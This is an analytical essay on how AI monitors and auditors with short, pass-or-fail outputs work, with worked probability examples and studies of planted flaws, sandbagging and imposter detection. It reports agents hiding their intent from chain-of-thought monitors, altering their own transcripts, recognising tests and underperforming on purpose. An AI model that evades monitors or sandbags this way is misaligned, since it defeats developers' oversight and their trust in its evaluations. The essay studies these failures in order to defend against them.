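A person who receives a bare flag has to work out what is wrong. Reading a 1,000-line record at five seconds a line takes 83 minutes, far more than the five minutes allowed above. An explanation could bring the time down to a minute or two, but it also gives a dishonest judge a way to persuade the reviewer.

Even honest explanations can make people too trusting. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

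*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where explanations help. People solved mazes with advice from an AI. When the maze was hard, an explanation made them less likely to accept bad advice, because checking the explained route took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less.

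The two experiments suggest that a good reason for a flag is one the reviewer can check quickly, though neither involved agents' logs and neither AI was trying to deceive anyone. For example, a reviewer can easily check "Line 412 sends the password file to an outside address", but not "The agent's overall conduct suggests an intention to steal data".

A judge can point a reviewer to the right place without writing prose. Choosing one line out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and choosing three takes about 27. The reviewer reads those lines and the ones around them and decides what they mean. Adding one of eight fixed labels, such as "data leak" or "deletion", takes 3 more bits.

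If all 10,089 flags came with a 10-bit pointer, the pointers would carry about 100,000 bits a month, more than the 80,800 that the flags themselves can carry. If only the 285 flags that survive the second judge came with one, the pointers would carry about 2,850 bits, which is still enough to leak several encryption keys to a reader who knows the code but far too little for a persuasive letter.

A pointer can also mislead. A dishonest second judge that couldn't avoid flagging an action could point to a harmless line nearby, and a busy reviewer might dismiss the flag after reading only that line. Some harm is spread over many steps that each look innocent, as in the PhD admissions agent example. Reviewers should therefore be free to read the rest of the record, and developers can occasionally check whether the lines that reviewers cleared were the ones that mattered.

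When reviewers need prose, they can treat it as a lead to follow up. *AI Safety at the Frontier* recommends this for a method in which an AI describes in writing what a model's activations mean. The AI invents specific details, but the general themes and recurring claims in its descriptions are more trustworthy. A reviewer who reads that an agent "planned to copy the file to a server in Oslo" should look for the copying command before believing any of it.

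### Training on flags

Once developers have a monitor that detects misbehaviour, it is tempting to train the agent to avoid being flagged. Suppose misbehaving gains the agent g points of reward, the monitor catches it with probability t, and each flag costs L points. Misbehaving then earns

g − tL

on average. Training can make this unprofitable for the agent, and the agent may stop misbehaving. But the agent can also increase its reward by lowering t, which means misbehaving in ways that the monitor doesn't catch.

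Suppose misbehaviour gains the agent g = 1 point and getting caught loses it L = 2 points. Misbehaviour that the monitor catches 90% of the time then earns −0.8 points on average, so training makes it rarer. A variant that the monitor catches only 20% of the time earns 0.6 points on average, so training makes it more common. This can happen if the agent stumbles on the variant now and then, even if it doesn't plan to evade the monitor or know that one exists.

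Discarding flagged runs before training has a similar effect. If the actions in the running example were training data, removing the flagged ones would take out 90 of the 100 harmful actions. The agent would still learn from the other 10, which are the ones the monitor couldn't detect.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model used as a monitor could read the reasoning of other models and detect when they exploited loopholes in their tasks. When the researchers penalised those models for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. This removed much of the monitor's evidence, so a drop in flags would have looked like an improvement in behaviour.

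According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even when the reward depends only on its outputs, an effect called feedback spillover. The same network writes both, so learning to produce acceptable answers can also change the reasoning it writes.

Developers can also break their own rule by accident. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had broken one of its safety rules for training reasoning models in at least seven released GPT-5 models. It noticed only after someone had built an automated check that alerts researchers to such mistakes and posts them for the whole company to see.

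An agent may try to influence its record even when nobody is using the record to train it. Henry reports that in the Hugging Face incident, agents looked into altering their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them, though there was no scorer. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed better ones. 凤凰网 gives a more reassuring account, reporting that METR had found no successful tampering with agents' reasoning.

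The usual precaution is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the agent's reward and use them to find the cause of the misbehaviour. If a monitor flags an agent for changing the program that grades it, developers can put that program where the agent can't reach it. The agent then can't cheat this way, whereas a penalty would have taught it something about what the monitor detects. Some causes are harder to remove, such as a general tendency to finish the task by any means.

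Even this use of flags puts some pressure on the agent. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags may be choosing the one that best hides its misbehavior. But choosing one version out of ten passes on at most 3.3 bits of information about the monitor, while training on the monitor's verdicts on a million actions could pass on tens of thousands.

A second monitor that is not used in training can show whether an agent has learned to hide its misbehaviour. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of an agent's misbehaviour before training, and developers then train the agent with a penalty for flags from the first monitor only. If flags from both monitors fall by the same proportion, the agent probably misbehaves less. If flags from the first nearly disappear while flags from the second stay the same, the agent has learned to avoid the first monitor.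 The comparison fails if the monitors are so alike that any behaviour that evades one also evades the other.

Some researchers try to train agents to be open about misbehaviour instead of penalising them for it. An edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes Verbalization Finetuning, which teaches a model to admit in its reasoning when it is exploiting a flaw in its task. Undetected exploitation fell from 88% to 6%. The method makes exploitation easier for a monitor to detect without rewarding the agent for avoiding flags, but it doesn't by itself stop the exploitation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* also reports that interrogating models as a remedy for misbehaviour can backfire by teaching them to lie.

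## Pass-or-fail verdicts on a whole model

Before releasing a model, a developer can ask an AI auditor for a single verdict on the whole model. The auditor can question the model and run it on test tasks, then either report "pass" or "fail" or pick one flaw from an agreed list. A list of 14 flaws plus "none found" allows 15 possible answers, so the auditor's answer carries at most 3.9 bits of information.

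A single pass-or-fail verdict is too short to carry text or an encryption key, but it may decide whether a model is released. A dishonest judge limited to yes or no can at most double the risk of a random verdict. But a random verdict would already release a dangerous model half the time, so a dishonest judge could release one every time. Nearly all the danger comes from a false "pass", which a dishonest auditor has to give only once. A false "fail" mostly wastes time and money, though it could also stop a safe model from replacing a dangerous one.

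### How much clean tests prove

Suppose a model causes harm in a fraction p of its runs, and an auditor watches n independent runs. The probability that none of them is harmful is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor that sees no harmful runs can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. With 10,000 runs and no harm, that limit is about 0.03%.

If one run in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who tests 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The auditor needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A popular model might do a million runs a day, and at that rate about 100 of them would be harmful.

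Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw of this kind. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance is still 3.9%. If releasing a flawed model is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the auditor should pass the model only when the chance is below about 0.1%, which takes about 47,000 clean runs.

These figures assume the auditor recognises every harmful run and raises no false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 100 of 10,000 harmless runs, and someone would have to investigate each flag before calling the test clean. The runs must also be independent. If harm depends on the situation, 10,000 runs built from 50 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 50 independent runs, for which the limit is 6%.

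A model that behaves differently under test does more damage to the calculation. If it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in those, the harm rate in testing is only (1 − r)p, and the limit on p becomes

3 / ((1 − r)n).

If a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well whenever it does, 10,000 clean tests are no stronger evidence than 100 tests it doesn't recognise. It could still misbehave as much as 3% of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested. If it recognises every test, clean results put no upper limit on that rate. The auditor doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises. A model that often considers whether it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did, may not change its behaviour as a result.

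*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against relying on current model evaluations to check that a system behaves as desired, because they can't assess what a model is inclined to do. Tests of ability can prove that a model is able to solve a problem but not that it is unable to, because it may have failed on purpose.

### Finding a planted flaw

Auditors are hard to evaluate because nobody has a full list of a real model's flaws. *AuditBench* avoids this problem by using models with planted flaws. Its researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

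The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the assistant had behaved that way. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method gave them evasive answers to imitate, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

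The auditor was an agent built on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
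| Chat, and a tool that had the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that began the model's replies for it in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a tool that altered the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three successful tools, a helper model wrote the many inputs. When the auditor had to write them itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because it often didn't write them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the auditor never used it. The honesty tool did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on those.

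Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Auditors averaged a 22.2% success rate on models trained on conversations and then penalized for confessing, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

Much of the difficulty was in thinking of the right hypothesis. If the auditor had chosen its ten guesses at random from the list of 14 behaviours, it would have included the right one 71% of the time, more often than it did with any of the tools. Giving an auditor a fixed list could therefore make its job much easier, but only for flaws that someone has thought to list.

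Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would wrongly fail a sound model. A stronger auditor would probably find more of the flaws, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Finding deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team of researchers to prepare five models and another to work out which of them were hiding their abilities. Two models did worse than they could unless their input contained a secret trigger. The other three weren't hiding their abilities, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

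The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and use probes. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model being a sandbagger:

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
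| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Passing all five without examining them would have been correct for three. After the first phase, a developer who released every model with a probability below 50% would have released only Cedar, the one model the auditors recommended as fit to deploy. After the second, the same developer would have released Maple, which was sound, and Oak, which was not.

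The models that were sound had odd habits that looked suspicious, while Cedar's wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. Time was also short. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that a few more training tests would probably have shown that Yew was sound and Oak was not.

Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. But a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do could train it this way before measuring it, without needing a verdict on whether it was hiding anything. Performance may be easier to restore in models that researchers have made to underperform using a trigger than in models that underperform for reasons of their own. The experiment also had only two sandbaggers and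 one team of auditors.

Auditors can also ask a model whether it is underperforming and check whether the answer is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested this on 13 models that they had trained to deny a hidden behaviour. Two of the models did badly on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. The paper measured lie detection by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

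Three detectors that used activations or the probabilities of the model's answers had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 when researchers simply told models to lie. On the trained models, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82. That judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to check that the models held their hidden beliefs and had discarded runs that showed no clear sign of them.

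Even a detector that is right about 82% of lies and 82% of honest answers is too inaccurate for a release decision. If the auditor starts out undecided, an "honest" verdict makes the auditor only 82% confident that the answer is honest. Cooney and colleagues give 95% as an example of the confidence a safety argument might need.

### A red light or a green light

When auditors are this unreliable, a developer would normally want to see their reasons, but those reasons can reveal secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem long before AI auditors existed. A country that dismantles a warhead under a treaty has to show that the warhead is real, but the measurements that would prove it could also reveal the warhead's design.

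*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a device that the two countries built to solve this problem. It measures the gamma radiation from a sealed container and compares it with what the declared material should emit. It then shows a green light if enough of the material is present and a red light if not, and deletes the measurements. Engineers call such a device an information barrier.

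Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, say an ideal inspection should clear every real warhead, raise an alarm on every fake, and reveal nothing else. The first two requirements also apply to AI monitors, and are measured by their false and true positive rates.

The device's owner worries that a hidden function could reveal the design to the inspector, while the inspector worries that one could make the device show green for a fake. Norway and Britain therefore designed the device together and made it from ordinary parts that the inspector could take away and check. After a measurement, the inspector could still check every part except the one that had processed the data.

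Checking the parts is hard if they include modern chips, which have millions of components too small for X-rays to show. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device built from about 500 parts, each around a centimetre across, with no digital chips. Only 15 of the parts carry the full signal from the detector. The device gives two counts instead of a pass-or-fail light, and the warhead's owner adds a sheet of uranium of secret thickness so that the counts are useful only for comparison with those from a known warhead. The paper leaves open how to check the detector and cables, and how to rule out tampering before delivery.

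An AI auditor is much harder to check than a modern chip. Inspectors can confirm that its weights are the agreed ones, but they can't tell from this whether it would favour one side.

Another approach is to avoid measuring the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to compare two objects without recording sensitive information, so there is none to protect afterwards. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

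Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that no such method can cover every check that relies on an outside judgement or experiment. For example, an inspector can't order a laboratory test of a secret molecule without revealing its structure. If the laboratory cryptographically signs its results, the molecule's owner can order the tests instead and prove to the inspector that the signed results support the claim, without revealing the results. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and the inspector has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. If an AI auditor signed its verdicts, the signature would prove where a verdict came from but not that it was right.

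### Letting an AI inspect a secret

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* gives the example of a regulator that wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data safely, and a business that wants to keep its code private. They agree on an AI model, the exact wording of the question and the two permitted answers. The model reads the code and answers "yes" or "no", and then the system erases everything the model has read.

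*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI models. The developer loads a model into secure hardware, the auditor loads the tests, and neither sees what the other supplies. The hardware runs the tests and puts a signed result in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes whole data centres that would have no outside connection and would release only short statements of compliance.

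The two sides have to trust different things:

| Part of the audit | What the inspected party must trust | What the inspector must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware | Only the verdict gets out | The agreed auditor really ran |
| The AI auditor | It doesn't use its verdicts to leak secrets | It is accurate and doesn't favour the inspected party |
| The question | The answer won't reveal an unrelated secret | The answer will reveal the kind of harm that matters |
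| The model or data | Nobody keeps a copy | It is the same model or data that the inspected party really uses |

The last entry in the inspector's column is especially hard to establish. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking a country's declared models from making sure that it has no undeclared ones. Even a perfect audit of a declared model would not reveal a second model in a hidden data centre. They also point out that a model can satisfy a technical rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

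*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) compares such systems to a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. The dog has no use for the other contents, as a human inspector might. Erasing an AI auditor's memory after each verdict makes it more like the dog, but prevents it from learning from earlier audits.

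An auditor that reveals only its verdict can keep secrets and still give the wrong one. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* reports a test in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model even in early 2025, judged whether puzzle solutions were correct. It was right only 35% of the time, worse than a coin flip. Today's models would do far better, but an inspector still needs to measure an auditor's error rates on cases with known answers.

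### How repeated questions leak secrets

An inspector can combine the answers to several questions. Suppose a developer wants to hide a model's exact score, from 0 to 100, on a test of dangerous abilities. The answer to "Is it above 50?" reveals at most one bit, but an inspector who asks seven questions that each halve the remaining range can work out the score.

Making the answers slightly inaccurate offers limited protection. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that someone who gets approximate answers to enough counting questions can reconstruct much of a secret database, as *Reconstruction and Secrecy under Approximate Distance Queries* (2025) recounts. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) explains that the random error must therefore grow with the number of answers, unless that number is fixed in advance.

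Adding random errors to a safety verdict would protect the developer's secrets, but it could lead to the release of a dangerous model. It is better to limit the number of questions. If both sides agree on ten yes/no questions beforehand, the answers reveal at most 10 bits. Retests have to count towards the limit, because a change from "pass" to "fail" gives a clue about what the developer changed. The time an audit takes can also reveal details such as the size of the code, so the hardware should output every verdict after the same delay.

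### What a report adds

In a 2009 exercise, British inspectors followed a mock warhead through a Norwegian facility. A device showed a red or green light, which gave one bit of information about what was in a container. The light was meant to be used alongside other evidence, and people judged whether the hosts had kept to the treaty. The inspectors also checked seals, camera footage and documents, then wrote a report on how confident they were in the whole process, and the hosts replied with their observations.

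A bare verdict leaves the developer with no grounds for an appeal. Baobab's developer could have responded to a report that treated the model's frequent double negatives as suspicious, but not to the word "fail" alone. A bare verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. At a 50% threshold, Oak would have passed by one percentage point.

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't help with repairs either. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong may just change something and submit the model again. If a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing each audit, and the results are independent, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Naming one of 14 possible flaws would take less than 4 bits and tell the developer where to look. A different auditor should then check the repair, in case the model has only learned to hide the flaw.

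Bare verdicts also make it hard for auditors to improve. If a model passes and later does harm, the verdict doesn't show whether the auditor tested for that harm and missed it or never tested for it. *AuditBench* examined its auditor's runs and found that the auditor was neglecting useful tools, which a success rate alone wouldn't have shown.

One compromise is to keep a full report inside the secure hardware and let an agreed appeal panel read it if someone disputes the verdict. The forum post *ai 2040 transparency plan* warns that even filtered reports could carry hidden copies of a model's weights. It describes a stricter arrangement in which auditors live at the data centre and may not leave or send information out, so everyone outside has to trust them. The weights are probably too large to leak through short, rare reports, since 50 pages hold only about 150 kilobytes of text, but a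 single page could reveal a valuable training method.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that countries could verify limits on AI development without waiting for technology that protects secrets. The United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code. The inspectors could explain their findings and follow up on anything suspicious, but they would also learn many of the secrets that a pass-or-fail verdict is meant to protect.

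## How monitoring compares with other uses of short answers

An AI system that can output only a few bits could do many jobs besides monitoring another AI. Entrants in Armstrong's 2019 *Contest* suggested that a low-bandwidth oracle could choose the company whose prisons would lead to the least reoffending, name the neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster, or point to the most serious bug in a program. Yes/no judgement gives the most value for the least risk only if it compares favourably with these uses on both.

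In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong announced that Wei Dai and an entrant called William_S shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions. Dai's oracle would name a place, such as a basement at certain coordinates, where police could find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. Police would search there, and the oracle's reward would depend on what they found. William_S's oracle would read a plan for building a safe AI and choose the most useful line of criticism from a list. People would spend equal time on its choice and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

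Both winners ask the oracle to find faults, as monitors and auditors do, but neither asks for a yes-or-no answer. Specifying a ten-metre square anywhere on Earth takes about 42 bits.

The table compares fault-finding and monitoring with four other jobs:

| Job | What a correct answer is worth | The worst a wrong answer can do | Can people check it later? | Does answering change the outcome? | Questions needed |
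|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a stock or research project | A better return on money or effort | Lose the money, or fund something harmful | Yes, within weeks or years | Often, because money helps the one it names | One per investment |
| Forecast an event | Time to prepare | Leave people in the path of a disaster | Yes, once the date has passed | Not for earthquakes, often for prices | One per event |
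| Point to a fault in a plan or program | A serious mistake found early | Waste a search while a worse fault stays hidden | Yes, by looking | No, the fault is already there | One per review |
| Check a formal proof | Certainty that the conclusion follows | Lead people to rely on a false result | Yes, at once | No | One per proof |
| Advise on a chess move | Sometimes the game | Lose the game | Partly, with a strong chess program | No, if the opponent can't hear | Up to about 40 per game |
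| Monitor an agent | Usually nothing, occasionally a disaster prevented | Let a disaster through, or block a vital action | Rarely for blocked actions | Yes, a block prevents the outcome | A million a month in the running example |

### When an answer changes which answer is best

An oracle that picks stocks can make its own answer correct, because people buy the stock it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question top answer preserving if giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Let L be the list of permitted answers, including a blank, ∅, which means that the oracle gave no answer. If o is the oracle's output and R(o′) is the reward for answer o′, the condition is

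argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where argmax means the answer in L with the highest expected reward. The left side is the answer that would have scored best if the oracle had stayed silent. The right side is the one that scores best when people hear it.

Suppose the oracle's reward is the percentage by which the stock it names rises. With no advice, a large company's stock would rise 5% and a small company's 4%. A recommendation adds 1 percentage point to the large company's rise and 10 to the small one's. The large company is the better answer without the recommendation's effect, but naming it earns 6 points and naming the small one earns 14, so the question fails the condition. Rewarding the oracle by the stock's rank doesn't fix this, because whichever of the two it names will come first. In one of Armstrong's sample questions, the programmer invests discreetly, which reduces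 the recommendation's effect.

A bug is in the program whether or not an oracle points to it, so fault-finding usually passes. But judges might favour the oracle's choice if they knew which one it was, so another entrant proposed mixing it with random choices before showing it to them.

A monitor's answers should not affect the outcomes used to score them. Monitoring fails this condition if developers reward the monitor for predicting what happens, because a correct "unsafe" flag leads to a block, which prevents the harm and makes the flag look wrong. Developers can fix this by asking the monitor what the action would do if it ran, but they then need another way to score its answers about blocked actions, since those actions never run.

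### One answer at the right moment

Chess provides a rare measurement of how much a few correct answers help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two equally weak versions of a chess program play each other, counting 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. A much stronger version could choose one or two of White's moves in each game.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
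| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

One well-timed move helped more than five randomly timed ones, and a single randomly timed move didn't help at all. The strong program decided when to step in by comparing the benefit of helping now with the expected benefit of waiting. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes about 5 bits, but much of the benefit came from choosing when to name it.

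Even 1 bit of information can be enough to decide a chess game. In a 1996 game against Viswanathan Anand, Garry Kasparov considered a tempting pawn move but couldn't make it work. The game ended in a draw, and his helpers then told him the move would have won. According to ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*, he realised that a single bit at the right moment could have changed the result.

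Most of a monitor's value also comes from a few verdicts. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, catching 90 harms a month makes up for 90,000 false alarms, and the monitor in the running example raises only 9,999. Averaged over a million verdicts, the net benefit is about 0.08 of a false alarm per verdict. Developers still have to ask for all million verdicts because they don't know in advance which ones will matter.

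### Advice from a possible enemy

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using chess to practise dealing with an untrustworthy oracle. A player gets advice from an AI that is far better at chess. The AI may want the player to win or to lose, and the player knows the odds of each but not which is true. The odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better still by following only some of it.

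Miller and colleagues suggested training the player, the opponent and both kinds of adviser by having them play many games. The researchers would then find out how high the probability of a friendly adviser must be before the player stops ignoring the advice. If that threshold were 40% rather than 20%, an oracle that might be unfriendly would be less useful.

A simpler game shows when an adviser can earn trust. A player opens two doors, one after the other, and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser first names the door with the great prize. A hostile adviser would never do so, because it could then use the player's trust only to make the player miss the small prize, at most. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the advice about the second door.

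Another door could hide a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and that does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would then give away the great prize to earn trust before sending the player into the trap, so good advice on the first door would no longer prove that the adviser can be trusted.

Monitoring resembles the game with the trap. A dishonest monitor loses little by correctly flagging thousands of minor thefts if it can later approve the one action that matters to it. A good record would be stronger evidence of honesty if the monitor had lost more by raising the earlier flags than it could gain from a later lie, but developers can't easily arrange that.

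People have tried the chess experiment on a very small scale. In the first game of *Deception Chess* (2023), a player called Alex had three advisers, two of whom wanted him to lose. Alex won, but he put a 70% probability on one of the liars being the honest adviser. He won by judging the moves instead of the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. One liar also helped him by accident. The liar invented a danger to Alex's queen to discourage what he thought was the best move, and the danger turned out to be real.

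The advisers were only moderately better than Alex, and the organiser ran only two games, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger advisers. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) cites a less encouraging experiment by Banovic and colleagues, in which people could be tricked into following a confident but untrustworthy chess AI even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one.

It may also be easier to mislead a weak player than to help one. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), strong chess programs split their side's moves with weaker partners. A program that aimed only to trick the weak opponent scored 62.5%, while one that aimed only to help its partner scored 57.0%. However, the first program tricked the opponent through moves on the board rather than through advice.

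More recent tests use language models. In *Under the Influence* (2026), one model browses websites, merges code or shops, while another sends it suggestions meant to help or mislead it. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), people answer trivia questions with an AI adviser, and another model monitors the adviser and labels it "malicious" or "normal". The monitoring model has to distinguish deliberate sabotage from honest mistakes, as an agent's monitor often must.

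### Why monitoring suits a short answer

A monitor helps decide whether to run a command, which is a choice between two options. An investor has to choose among thousands of companies and decide how much to buy, so a yes-or-no answer settles only a small part of the decision.

A monitor's question also stays the same, so developers can work out in advance what each answer will trigger. One contest entry asked the oracle to pick the course of action with the best consequences from a list written by people. This method could be applied to almost any decision, but people would have to check every new list for options that could be disastrous.

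Software can act on a flag without showing it to anyone. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, tested how much this matters. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed and voted on each move in games against a chess program. In some games, one copy was an imposter that argued for weak moves. A small outside model read the discussion and estimated the probability that each agent was the imposter. The results are in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and each is the median of 20 games.

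| Arrangement | Final advantage |
|---|---|
| No imposter, no detector | +198 |
| Imposter, no detector | −284.5 |
| Imposter, agents see the detector's scores | +30.5 |
| Imposter, software removes any agent scoring above 50% | +262 |

Removing the suspect without telling the other agents worked far better than showing them the scores. Even correct scores could do harm. In games with no imposter, agents that had backed the best move against the majority abandoned it 31% of the time without the scores and 85% with them. Some treated a low suspicion score as a sign that a teammate was good at chess.

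The comparison isn't quite even. When the software could remove the imposter, the imposter was the same agent throughout a game, but in the other tests it changed at random from turn to turn. Acting silently for only one turn at a time was also less effective than removing the agent for the rest of the game. Le Mercier and colleagues regard +262 and +198 as equivalent. They studied only one model and one game.

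Mistaken blocks are often easy to put right. A developer can run a harmless command an hour late, but a chess player can't take back a bad move. This makes a monitor worth using even if it is quite likely to be dishonest. Suppose an honest monitor prevents 90 harms a month, a dishonest one prevents none, and both cause 9,999 ordinary false alarms. If p is the probability that the monitor is honest and a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, acting on its flags is worthwhile when

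90,000p > 9,999,

which means that p only has to be above about 11%. The calculation assumes that the agent's work stays the same and that the dishonest monitor doesn't block anything vital.

### Where other jobs do better

A developer seldom has a clear way to check whether a monitor was right to block an action. Some other short answers are easier to check. People can eventually compare a stock pick with the market. In one test in *The Point of No Return* (2026), a guide may name only one of four directions in a maze, and researchers count the answer as deceptive if it isn't on a shortest path.

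A question can have a clear outcome and still not be useful. A contest entrant who had taken part in a forecasting project recalled a peace treaty that collapsed two days after it was signed. Forecasters who had rightly expected no lasting peace lost points because the question covered only the signing. Similarly, a monitor asked whether an agent is "deceptive" could correctly answer no and let through a harmful action by a careless agent.

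Monitoring also differs from earthquake forecasting because the agent may change its behaviour to avoid detection. Le Mercier and colleagues trained a simple classifier on pairs of words in the agents' messages. It had an F1 of 0.99 on the early imposters but only 0.02 on later ones that had adapted to avoid detection. Their small language model still had an F1 of about 0.62 on the later imposters, and adjusting it with 20 labelled examples of a new kind of imposter added 0.19 on average. A developer would have to find those examples first, perhaps after the new imposter had done some damage.

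Another disadvantage of monitoring is the number of questions it involves. Episodic reward is practical for one funding decision a year but not for a million commands a month. A dishonest monitor can also choose which of a million answers to falsify, and its verdicts together can carry a long message.

The most serious objection to monitoring is that it mostly reduces harm from another AI agent, which a developer could avoid entirely by not running that agent. An oracle that gives good advice on research projects, by contrast, can leave people better off than if they had never built it. The agent may do enough useful work to justify its risks, but then the monitor's value depends on how much of that work people would have allowed without the monitor.

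In the earlier case of a developer who gives the agent eight times as much work after installing a monitor, the number of harmful actions that go ahead each month changes from 86 to 80 if the monitor is honest and to 800 if it flags nothing. The expected number is

80p + 800(1 − p) = 800 − 720p,

which is below 86 only if p is above about 99.2%. The value of the extra work could justify a lower figure, but the developer would need far more confidence than the 11% that was enough when the agent's work stayed the same.

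Fault-finding avoids most of these problems. If an oracle must name one of a million lines of code and one of eight types of bug, its answer carries about 23 bits, and experts examine the line before anyone changes anything. A dishonest oracle can waste their time or draw attention away from a worse bug, but it can't certify the program as safe, because it can't answer "no bugs". For a developer who has a week to inspect a program, this is a safer use of an untrusted AI than letting it approve live commands. Monitoring has the advantage against fast attacks, such as a theft that takes a second, which fault-finding can't stop.

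### Checking a proof without an oracle

Proof-checking seems to suit a yes/no oracle even better. A formal proof is a list of statements, each either an accepted starting point or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The oracle's answer is right or wrong regardless of who hears it, and one correct "yes" could settle an important question.

One contest entry included an oracle that would read proofs and answer only 0 or 1. The entry's author thought the oracle might also help test mechanical designs and ideas for AI safety. Another participant replied that people could build the checker without AI by programming in the rules of logic. Proof checkers such as Lean already work this way. A small program can check each step without any information about the theorem's purpose, and it has no aims that could lead it to give a false answer.

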